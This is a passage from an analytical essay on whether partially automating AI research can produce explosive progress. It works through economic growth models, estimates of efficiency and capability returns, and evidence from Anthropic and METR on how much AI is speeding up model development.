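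The same model explains why they tie explosive growth to full automation. Suppose machines permanently do 90% of the tasks in producing new ideas. As machines multiply, their tasks stop being a constraint, and research effort eventually grows only as fast as the number of human researchers. Raising the automated share from 50% to 90% therefore gives research a one-time boost, after which the long-run growth rate returns to what it was, as long as ideas get harder to find. At 100%, no scarce human input remains. New ideas lead to more machines, which produce more ideas, and growth becomes infinite in finite time unless ideas become too hard to find.

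This result depends on σ. If σ is exactly 1, Aghion and colleagues find that growth can explode once machines do enough of the tasks, even if they don't do all of them. If σ is above 1, researchers are not necessary, and accumulating machines could make growth explode without further automation. This is one reason they consider a σ below 1 the natural case.

Charles Jones, one of the three economists, has since described choosing research directions as a task that people still have to do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that computers invert matrices at great speed, but "we humans must still decide what matrix to invert, what hypothesis to test". He expects growth to accelerate only once the vast majority of such weak links, though not necessarily all, are gone.

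*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper by Jones and Tonetti (2026), applies the same reasoning to US history. They estimate that, within individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people. Automating a task therefore helps mainly by replacing a slowly improving person with a fast-improving machine. Their projections are still modest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their projections that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. These projections cover the whole economy, which has many more kinds of bottleneck than an AI company's research, so they are weak evidence of how fast AI itself could improve.

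### A ceiling that depends on an unknown number

Tadepalli applies the model to AI research and derives the most that a laboratory could do if it had unlimited AI labour for the automated tasks:

ceiling = (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the automated share of research work, and the ceiling is expressed as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone. If σ is 0, the formula gives the same answer as Amdahl's law. In the 33-day example, α is 30/33 and the ceiling is 11.

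If AI does 90% of the work and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0, output can rise to at most 10 times what humans could produce alone. People stop doing the automated tasks and move to the rest, so each remaining task gets ten times as many people. If σ is 0.61, the limit is about 366 times. Moving people still contributes a factor of 10, and the remaining factor of about 37 arises because abundant automated work partly makes up for the shortage of human work.

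| σ | Ceiling with 50% automated | Ceiling with 90% automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2× | 10× |
| 0.17 | 2.3× | 16× |
| 0.5 | 4× | 100× |
| 0.61 | 5.9× | 366× |
| 0.67 | 8.2× | 1,070× |
| 0.83 | 59× | 763,000× |

Nobody knows which row is right. Tadepalli writes that "no estimate of σ exists" for AI research. He takes 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation and allows for anything from 0 to 0.83. Other models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 or 0.67. These values draw on estimates of how well capital substitutes for labour in whole economies, which may be a poor guide to a laboratory. The nearest evidence from AI research is about how easily compute for experiments can replace researchers, which is a different question, and the answers range from not at all to very easily.

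The formula therefore does not rule out explosive progress under partial automation. Effort always has a ceiling while people do some of the work and σ is below 1, but that ceiling can be high. Even if λ in the growth equation is only 0.5, a 366-fold ceiling on effort would let progress go about 19 times as fast, enough to fit a year and a half of progress into a month. A tenfold ceiling would let it go only about three times as fast.

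A laboratory would also need an enormous amount of AI labour to approach the higher ceiling. The next table applies Tadepalli's model to a laboratory with 90% of its work automated and a σ of 0.61.

| AI labour, as a multiple of the human staff | Research capacity, as a multiple of the staff alone | Extra capacity from 1% more AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0.89% |
| 100 | 68 | 0.66% |
| 1,000 | 207 | 0.31% |
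| 10,000 | 315 | 0.09% |
| Unlimited | 366 | 0% |

A chain in which people still do a tenth of the work can speed itself up for a while, but not indefinitely, because the feedback loop weakens, as the last column shows. In the earlier worked example, growth accelerated only if a 1% better technology added more than 0.5% to research effort. If a 1% better technology supplies 1% more AI labour, the loop accelerates until AI labour is about 280 times the human staff and research capacity is about 124 times what the staff could do alone. After that, growth slows. If σ were 0, acceleration would stop at 10 times.

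Tadepalli's model leaves out factors that could raise or lower these numbers. It divides tasks into those that AI can do and those that only people can do, so it doesn't account for AI that helps a person choose faster. In the 33-day example, a tool that halved the time a person spends choosing would raise the limit from 11 to 22. The model also includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, and a shortage of compute for experiments could hold research well below that limit.

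### Growth spurts

The examples so far treat AI technology as a single quantity that improves evenly. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help much more with some parts of model training than with others. They expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls.

One cause is a second algorithm that AI does not improve. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂. The compute cost of each is one divided by its efficiency, and the costs add up:

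1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of compute, for a total of 100. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55, so training is about 1.8 times as efficient overall. A hundredfold improvement brings the total down to 50.5, and no improvement to the second process can bring it below 50. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of days.

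The feedback loop weakens for the same reason. At first, making the second process 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold improvement, another 1% gain raises it by only 0.09%. AI could keep improving the second process at an accelerating rate while having less and less effect on the next model. Progress would pick up again only if AI began to improve the first process too.

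Speeding up one step can have little effect on the whole process. AlphaEvolve made a kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. The kernel therefore probably took up about 5% of training time, so even a version that ran instantly would have saved at most about 5%.

The other cause is a natural maximum. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the highest possible efficiency, no AI can make it more than twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. An AI system that is good only at problems like the kernel would produce a burst of efficiency gains and then run out of them.

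Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where results are cheap to check, such as making a trained model cheaper to run. They expect smaller ones for new model architectures, which are expensive to test. This is a guess from first principles, and they call for data on which algorithms AI is improving. If they are right, choosing what to research will probably be among the later tasks to benefit, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. Faster AI progress would then not be enough to show that an explosion had begun, because a growth spurt would look the same at first.

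### Why "steady" is the wrong word

If the human staff, the stock of chips and the automated share all stay fixed, partial automation brings a finite speed-up and growth then fades, so the common claim that it brings steady gains is not quite right.

With a fixed human staff, the doublings in the earlier worked example took 12, 17, 24 and 34 months. Suppose automation raises research effort to ten times the original level and no further. The doublings now take 1.2, 1.7, 2.4 and 3.4 months, and each later one still takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. The first seven fit into about 30 months, in which the original staff would have managed two. The eighth takes almost 14 months, longer than the 12-month doubling before automation. These gains are large and would look explosive during the first year, but the pace would not last.

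Steady exponential growth needs research effort that keeps growing. In this example, 10% annual growth in effort supports 20% annual growth in technology. With fixed inputs, growth stays exponential only if the feedback loop has exactly the right strength, which Cunningham and colleagues call a knife-edge. The fairly regular progress of recent years has relied on very fast growth in inputs. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, according to figures Tadepalli cites, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. We can't tell from that record what partial automation would do if hiring and chip production stopped growing.

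Automating a growing share of research tasks can substitute for hiring more researchers. If AI takes over a tenth of the remaining human tasks every year, the number of researchers per remaining task grows by about 11% a year, even if no one is hired. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can then remain exponential, although their model also lets the stock of machines grow. With a fixed stock of chips, each newly automated task would leave less compute for the others, so AI would also have to keep getting more efficient.

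## Whether an explosion needs every step automated

Economists who tie explosive growth to full automation usually assume that the automated share of research rises to some level and stays there. Tadepalli considers a share that never stops rising. In his model, AI progress can accelerate indefinitely on a fixed stock of chips even though people always do some of the research. Whether it does depends on how quickly the human share shrinks.

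Most earlier studies start from a later stage of automation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, for example, assumes AI can already do all of AI research and considers whether software would then improve faster and faster. Tadepalli's version is easier to test, because we can observe how fast automation is advancing today.

### Capability and efficiency

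The laboratory in the model has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of compute. Better AI technology (A in the growth equation) helps it by raising *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency*, the research output that AI gets from each unit of compute on those tasks.

Tadepalli uses "capability" and "efficiency" more narrowly than most people do. An AI system gains capability when it learns to debug training runs it previously could not handle. It gains efficiency when it writes the same code at half the cost, or better code at the same cost. Tadepalli also uses "compute" narrowly, to mean only the chips that run AI researchers and not those used to train models or run experiments.

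Two numbers connect these quantities to the level of technology. When A rises by 1%, the human share of tasks falls by μ (mu) percent and efficiency rises by η (eta) percent:

human share = A^(−μ)

efficiency = c × A^η

If μ is 0.5, the share of tasks left to people approaches zero as technology improves but never reaches it. A hundredfold improvement leaves them with 10% of the tasks, and a ten-thousandfold improvement leaves them with 1%.

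Tadepalli proves that the model produces an explosion if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1 − σ)β (capability)

As before, λ measures how much faster progress gets with extra research effort, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. He assumes that σ is below 1.

If research effort stays the same, a 1% improvement in technology lowers the percentage growth rate by β percent, because the next idea is harder to find. But it also supplies η percent more AI labour, which can raise the growth rate by up to λη percent. Progress can keep accelerating only if this gain is larger than the loss, which is the efficiency condition.

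The capability condition is the same comparison applied to the ceiling that human tasks place on research. When the human share falls by μ percent, the ceiling rises by μ/(1 − σ) percent. The closer σ is to 1, the more slowly the human share needs to shrink. In the long run, research effort grows only as fast as the slower of AI labour and the ceiling.

### Why neither is enough alone

If AI becomes cheaper very quickly but learns few new tasks, the Baumol effect sets in and the remaining human tasks hold research back.

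An explosion can also fail in the opposite case, where AI quickly learns to do nearly everything but needs as much compute to run as before. The same chips then have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less AI labour. Total research effort can't exceed what the human staff and those chips can do together. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they add AI researchers. Without these gains, growth fades as it would with a fixed human staff.

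The table applies his equations to a laboratory whose chips can initially run as many AI researchers as it has people, although AI can't yet do any of the tasks. It shows the pace of progress, meaning technology's percentage growth rate relative to the initial rate. I set λ = 1, β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5 to keep the arithmetic easy, so the conditions require η above 0.5 and μ above 0.25.

| Improvement in technology | Both conditions hold (η = 1, μ = 0.5) | Only efficiency holds (η = 1, μ = 0.2) | Only capability holds (η = 0.4, μ = 0.5) |
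|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 4-fold | 1.6× | 0.85× | 1.3× |
| 100-fold | 5.5× | 0.62× | 0.73× |
| 10,000-fold | 51× | 0.40× | 0.41× |
| 1,000,000-fold | 500× | 0.25× | 0.25× |

When only the capability condition holds, progress speeds up for a while because spare AI labour can be used on newly automated tasks. Progress slows once no spare labour is left.

The conditions describe the long run and can be misleading about the next few years. If the chips could initially run only one AI researcher for every hundred people, the pace in the first case would fall to a fifth of its starting value before it recovered, and it would not pass that starting value until technology had improved about 10,000-fold. Both conditions can therefore hold while progress is slowing. So Tadepalli's results are compatible with a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who find that the feedback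 loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

### How Tadepalli estimates the two rates

Technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure μ, η and β separately. Tadepalli instead divides the growth rate of efficiency over recent years by the growth rate of research effort, and calls this ratio the efficiency returns. The efficiency condition, which an explosion requires, holds if the ratio is above 1.

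He measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. He combines four estimates of efficiency, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running openly available models that reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, that cost has fallen about 3.2-fold a year.

The other half of the weight is split equally among three estimates based on training. Two imply that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold and 2.7-fold a year. The third implies about 1.1-fold, because it includes only the improvements that work equally well at any scale of training. The weighted average is about 2.5-fold a year. Efficiency has therefore grown at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, and research effort has grown at 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

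Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows which AI research tasks are automated. Anthropic has sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task and rated each one, but it has published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

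He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. The human share is then the fraction of research hours that people spend on tasks longer than the horizon. To estimate it, he needs to know how research time is divided between short and long tasks.

He assumes that task lengths above about four hours follow a Pareto tail, meaning that the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). He estimates k = 1.31 from the times people took on METR's tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human work and leaves 2^(−1.31), or about 40%. If people did 20% of the work before a doubling, they would do about 8% after it and about 3% after the next.

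The time horizon of leading AI models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Part of that growth came from training on more compute, which the model holds fixed, so Tadepalli credits only 46% of the growth to better software. On these figures, software progress alone would shrink the human share by about two-thirds a year. With σ at 0.61, that is 3.45 times as fast as the capability condition requires.

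### What the simulations found

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values.

| | Main estimate | Median simulation | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

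The median for capability is well below the main estimate because the typical simulation uses lower values of k and σ.

Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence, and the data describe past rather than current AI development. In his summary for GovAI, the research institute where he works, he calls such an explosion "plausible but uncertain".

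He puts more trust in his finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations. In 37%, the capability condition holds but the efficiency condition does not, while the reverse happens in only 7%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. At the main estimate, cutting efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion.

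If this is right, whether AI labour gets cheap fast enough would matter more than the work AI still can't do, and the common claim about partial automation would be about the wrong obstacle.

But the capability estimate is less robust than its distance from the threshold suggests. The value of k is fitted to only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours, and the longest took people 18.5 hours. Including tasks from one hour upwards lowers k from 1.31 to 0.52. That would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4, and setting σ to 0 instead has nearly the same effect. Making both changes reduces the returns to about 0.5, and the condition fails.

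If k is 1.31, the fitted pattern also implies that tasks taking a person a month or more make up an oddly small share of the work, less than 1% of all hours spent on tasks longer than four hours. This might be true if a laboratory can break every long project into short, separate pieces. But if some projects can't be divided this way, people would keep much more of the work than the estimate suggests.

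More recent data could change the figures in either direction. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes a November 2026 METR study of Anthropic, which found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster progress would raise the returns if research effort had grown at the same rate as before. But METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. If that is right, headcount would understate the growth in research effort and make the returns look too high.

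### If AI never takes over research direction

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion similar to Tadepalli's. They model research across several sectors of the economy and find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues call this indirect evidence, which seems fair because the model shows what could happen under certain assumptions and doesn't measure what is happening.

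For research direction, Tadepalli's most important assumption is that AI eventually automates any given task. If choosing directions makes up 10% of research work and AI never does it, either because it can't or because the company doesn't allow it, the human share falls towards 10% and no further.

Tadepalli does not work through this case, but the result follows from his ceiling. Once the human share stops shrinking, μ is effectively zero, and the capability condition becomes 0 > (1 − σ)β, which is false whenever ideas get harder to find and σ is below 1. Research effort then levels off, and the pace of progress eventually falls towards zero, even if coding gets faster or AI labour gets cheaper.

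The next table uses the same laboratory as before, with η = 1 and μ = 0.5 for the tasks that AI can eventually learn. It compares fixed blocks of two sizes with a human share that keeps shrinking.

| Improvement in technology | Human share keeps shrinking | 1% always stays human | 10% always stays human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 4-fold | 1.6× | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| 100-fold | 5.5× | 5.0× | 2.3× |
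| 10,000-fold | 51× | 20× | 0.84× |
| 1,000,000-fold | 500× | 8.2× | 0.10× |

With a fixed block of 10%, the pace peaks at about 2.4 times its starting value. With a block of 1%, it peaks at about 21 times, fast enough to fit two years of progress into little more than a month. The explosion condition fails in both cases, but most people would call the second an explosion while it lasted. So in this model, explosive progress requires automated research direction if "explosive" means acceleration that never stops. If "explosive" means years of progress in months, whether progress requires this depends on the size of the human block and on σ.

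Early evidence would not show which case we are in. After a hundredfold improvement in technology, the pace of progress is 5.5 times its starting value if the human share keeps shrinking and 5.0 times if 1% always stays human. No current measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two cases, although they lead to very different outcomes later.

A more informative question is whether the human part of research direction can keep shrinking. If a person has to approve every experiment, the number of approvals grows with the amount of research. If people only decide which methods go into the next flagship model, AI can make thousands of smaller choices between human decisions. People could stay in charge in both cases, but requiring approval for every experiment would hold research back far sooner.

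### Short decisions that are hard to make

The calibration also handles research direction poorly, because it measures a task's difficulty by its length. Suppose a research lead takes an hour to decide whether a promising result justifies a large training run. The decision may draw on ten years of experience, and few people may be able to make it well. Tadepalli counts it as a one-hour task, which AI can do as soon as its time horizon passes one hour.

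METR's tasks also differ from such decisions in that they have a clear scope, need little outside context and are usually scored automatically. METR rates them on 16 features that make real work messy, and the average task has about three. A choice of research direction might have most of them, and it could take months to find out whether the choice was good. The time horizon on METR's tasks could keep doubling while AI got better at choosing directions much more slowly. The estimate of 3.45 is therefore best read as applying to the well-specified part of research.

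Weighting tasks by the hours they take has a similar effect. If research leads spend 2% of the laboratory's time choosing directions, those choices count for 2% of the work. A complete lack of AI progress on them would barely affect the overall automated share until almost everything else was automated.

The technologist Ramez Naam doubts that an explosion is imminent, according to Noahpinion, partly because in OpenAI's data, AI automates only short chunks of research. In Tadepalli's model, short chunks don't prevent an explosion in the long run if they lengthen quickly enough. But if poor judgement holds AI back, longer chunks would not be enough, and Naam's doubt would still apply even after AI could work alone for weeks.

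Tadepalli also assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within each task, so an AI system that does a task brilliantly is worth the same as one that does it adequately at a lower cost. He criticizes the standard growth equation for letting enough weak researchers match a strong one, and he acknowledges that this criticism also applies to his own model within single tasks, though he finds the assumption easier to accept there. The assumption is plausible for fixing bugs, where many attempts by a cheaper system will often find the answer and a test can confirm it. It is much less plausible for choosing what to research next, because combining many mediocre opinions may not produce a good one.

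These problems could make the model too optimistic about an explosion, but another simplification could make it too pessimistic. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, only that task would become more efficient in the model. Even a large gain there would add little to research as a whole, because tasks are poor substitutes for one another. In a real laboratory, better choices could make every experiment more valuable, including those that AI already designs and runs. Tadepalli notes that his model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

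## What automating engineering work has yielded so far

Tadepalli had to estimate his conditions from benchmarks and headcounts. Records from inside an AI company are a more direct test of the claim that automating engineering brings only steady gains. Anthropic has published several such measures, most of which it collected itself. They cover different stages of research, from lines of code to the capabilities of finished models.

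### From lines of code to research output

Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the lines added to its production code in May 2026 to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracing has gaps and because people did not write all of the remaining lines by hand.

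The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to them for that long.

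In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

There are good reasons to discount such answers. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these. The calibration problem also affects the March survey. Technical workers in a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

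Anthropic also runs an objective test in which it gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up. The result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

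AI can increase coding activity much more than it increases finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The ratio may be different for research results in an AI laboratory, but the gap is a reason to doubt that eight times as much code means anything close to eight times as much progress.

### The R&D Automation Index

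In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that covers research as well as coding. The company weighted its 378 categories of task by staff time and had its own models rate each one on Epoch AI's scale. The ratings draw on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

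Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so about two-thirds was at level 3, where AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. None of it had reached level 5, where an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution without a person.

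The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If Claude did its 26% with no human time and nothing else had changed, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to about 1.35 times. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people still supervise the tasks that Claude leads. Like Tadepalli's model, the index gives short decisions little weight.

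### Is progress twice as fast?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a test of how much automating research speeds up AI progress overall. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions in the July 2026 version. First, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI's automation of research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

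In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, states that the company's internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration".

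Seven weeks later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the November 10 filing, in which the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers both expected and observed progress.

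METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared between the September and November decisions. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

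If AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold with the models it had in mid-July. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

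The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices of method give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

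Estimates of acceleration also depend heavily on the chosen starting date. Analysts make these estimates by fitting one line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it estimated that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the second line began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6.

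The choice of models has a smaller effect. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no change in the underlying rate.

Outsiders cannot settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

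Even a real doubling could have another cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score of any developer began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, before coding agents existed in their current form. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the recent acceleration is in addition to that one. But METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

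### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

A company could double its pace and then slow down again. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate in three steps how much research effort each improvement must add for acceleration to sustain itself.

They first estimate the returns to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so in the long run 1% more effort raises efficiency by about 1%. Next, they estimate how much efficiency must rise to gain one ECI point. Across existing models, 1% more training compute goes with about 0.065 more points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, one point requires an efficiency gain of about 15%.

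A model that scores one point higher must raise research effort by about 15% for the next point to come at the same pace. If it raises effort by more, progress accelerates. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to maintain that pace.

Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see how close the company is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Early estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not clearly above zero, and one influential study found that it made them less productive. The calculation therefore assumes no gain at the start and uses the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for the end. That works out to about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. At 15% per point, productivity would have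 risen about ninefold.

The threshold is sensitive to how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ. The table repeats the calculation with several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, keeping their assumption that research effort triples each year. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training.

| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
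|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Pretraining of the largest models | 18% |
| 3× | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5× | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10× | All stages of development | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than efficiency, the returns to research are lower and the threshold is higher.

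The figure of 9% per point is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would reduce the 9% to about 4%. Survey respondents also reported on their own output, but research depends on compute as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If human work contributes a third of research effort, making it four times as productive multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point.

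The data are also mismatched, since the survey concerned Mythos Preview and the 16 points come from Opus 4.8. *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 change by Epoch AI to the statistical method behind the index, so new scores may not fit the old calculation exactly.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, and newer reports from Anthropic's staff support this. The Indian Express reports that people who used the company's best internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Doubling research productivity would exceed the 15% threshold if fewer than about five points separated the two models. But these self-reports are even less rigorous than those in the March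 survey, and they again measure people's own output, so they can't establish that the loop has passed the threshold.

### Absorbed gains or a strengthening loop

If engineers are 12 times as productive but models improve only 1.9 times as fast, other steps in AI development may be limiting progress. How much they limit it is disputed. Anthropic argued that doubling overall progress would require productivity gains about ten times larger than those it observed, or about 40-fold given the fourfold gain in its survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects that figure and guesses that progress would double if everyone worked about five times as fast.

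The next table shows what each view implies, assuming that every further doubling of staff productivity speeds up progress by the same proportion.

| Staff productivity | Pace of progress if 40× is needed to double it | Pace of progress if 5× is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| 12× | 1.6× | 2.9× |

METR's figure of 1.9 falls between the two results for 12 times. With both results, either much of the gain is lost between a person's own work and the finished model, or the staff overestimate how much AI helps them. At Anthropic, work piles up in human code review. It also piles up in choosing what to pursue, since the company says its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and projects than it can follow up.

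A bottleneck can also become the next thing that AI automates. Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. As long as AI keeps taking over the steps where work piles up, the company can lose much of each gain and still speed up. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, although thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

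I think the second reading fits the past year somewhat better. People at Anthropic still direct the research, and METR attributes much of the acceleration to their use of AI as an assistant. If METR is right, automating part of the chain has already sped up progress rather than just keeping it steady.

This is still some way from showing that the acceleration could sustain itself, because Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. We also can't infer from a doubling which path the company is on, because in the version of Tadepalli's model where people always keep 10% of the work, the pace more than doubles before it falls.

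The acceleration may also cover a narrower range of work than the index suggests, since METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could improve rapidly at improving algorithms without improving much at less tidy work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

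## What choosing the research direction contributes

Anthropic's staff already come up with more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. As engineering gets easier, the number of options will grow, and someone will have to choose among them. Whether explosive progress requires AI to make those choices depends on how much more progress comes from choosing well than from doing more work.

Choosing a research direction includes at least proposing ideas, ranking them, deciding how much compute each one gets, and stopping lines of work that are failing. People who are good at one of these can be bad at another. For example, a researcher may have excellent ideas but also keep working on bad ones for months.

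### A hundred experiments a year

In a hypothetical laboratory, researchers propose 1,000 ideas a year. Fifty of them (5%) would work, but nobody can tell which. The laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments and enough engineering time to build 200, so it runs 100 and gets about five successes.

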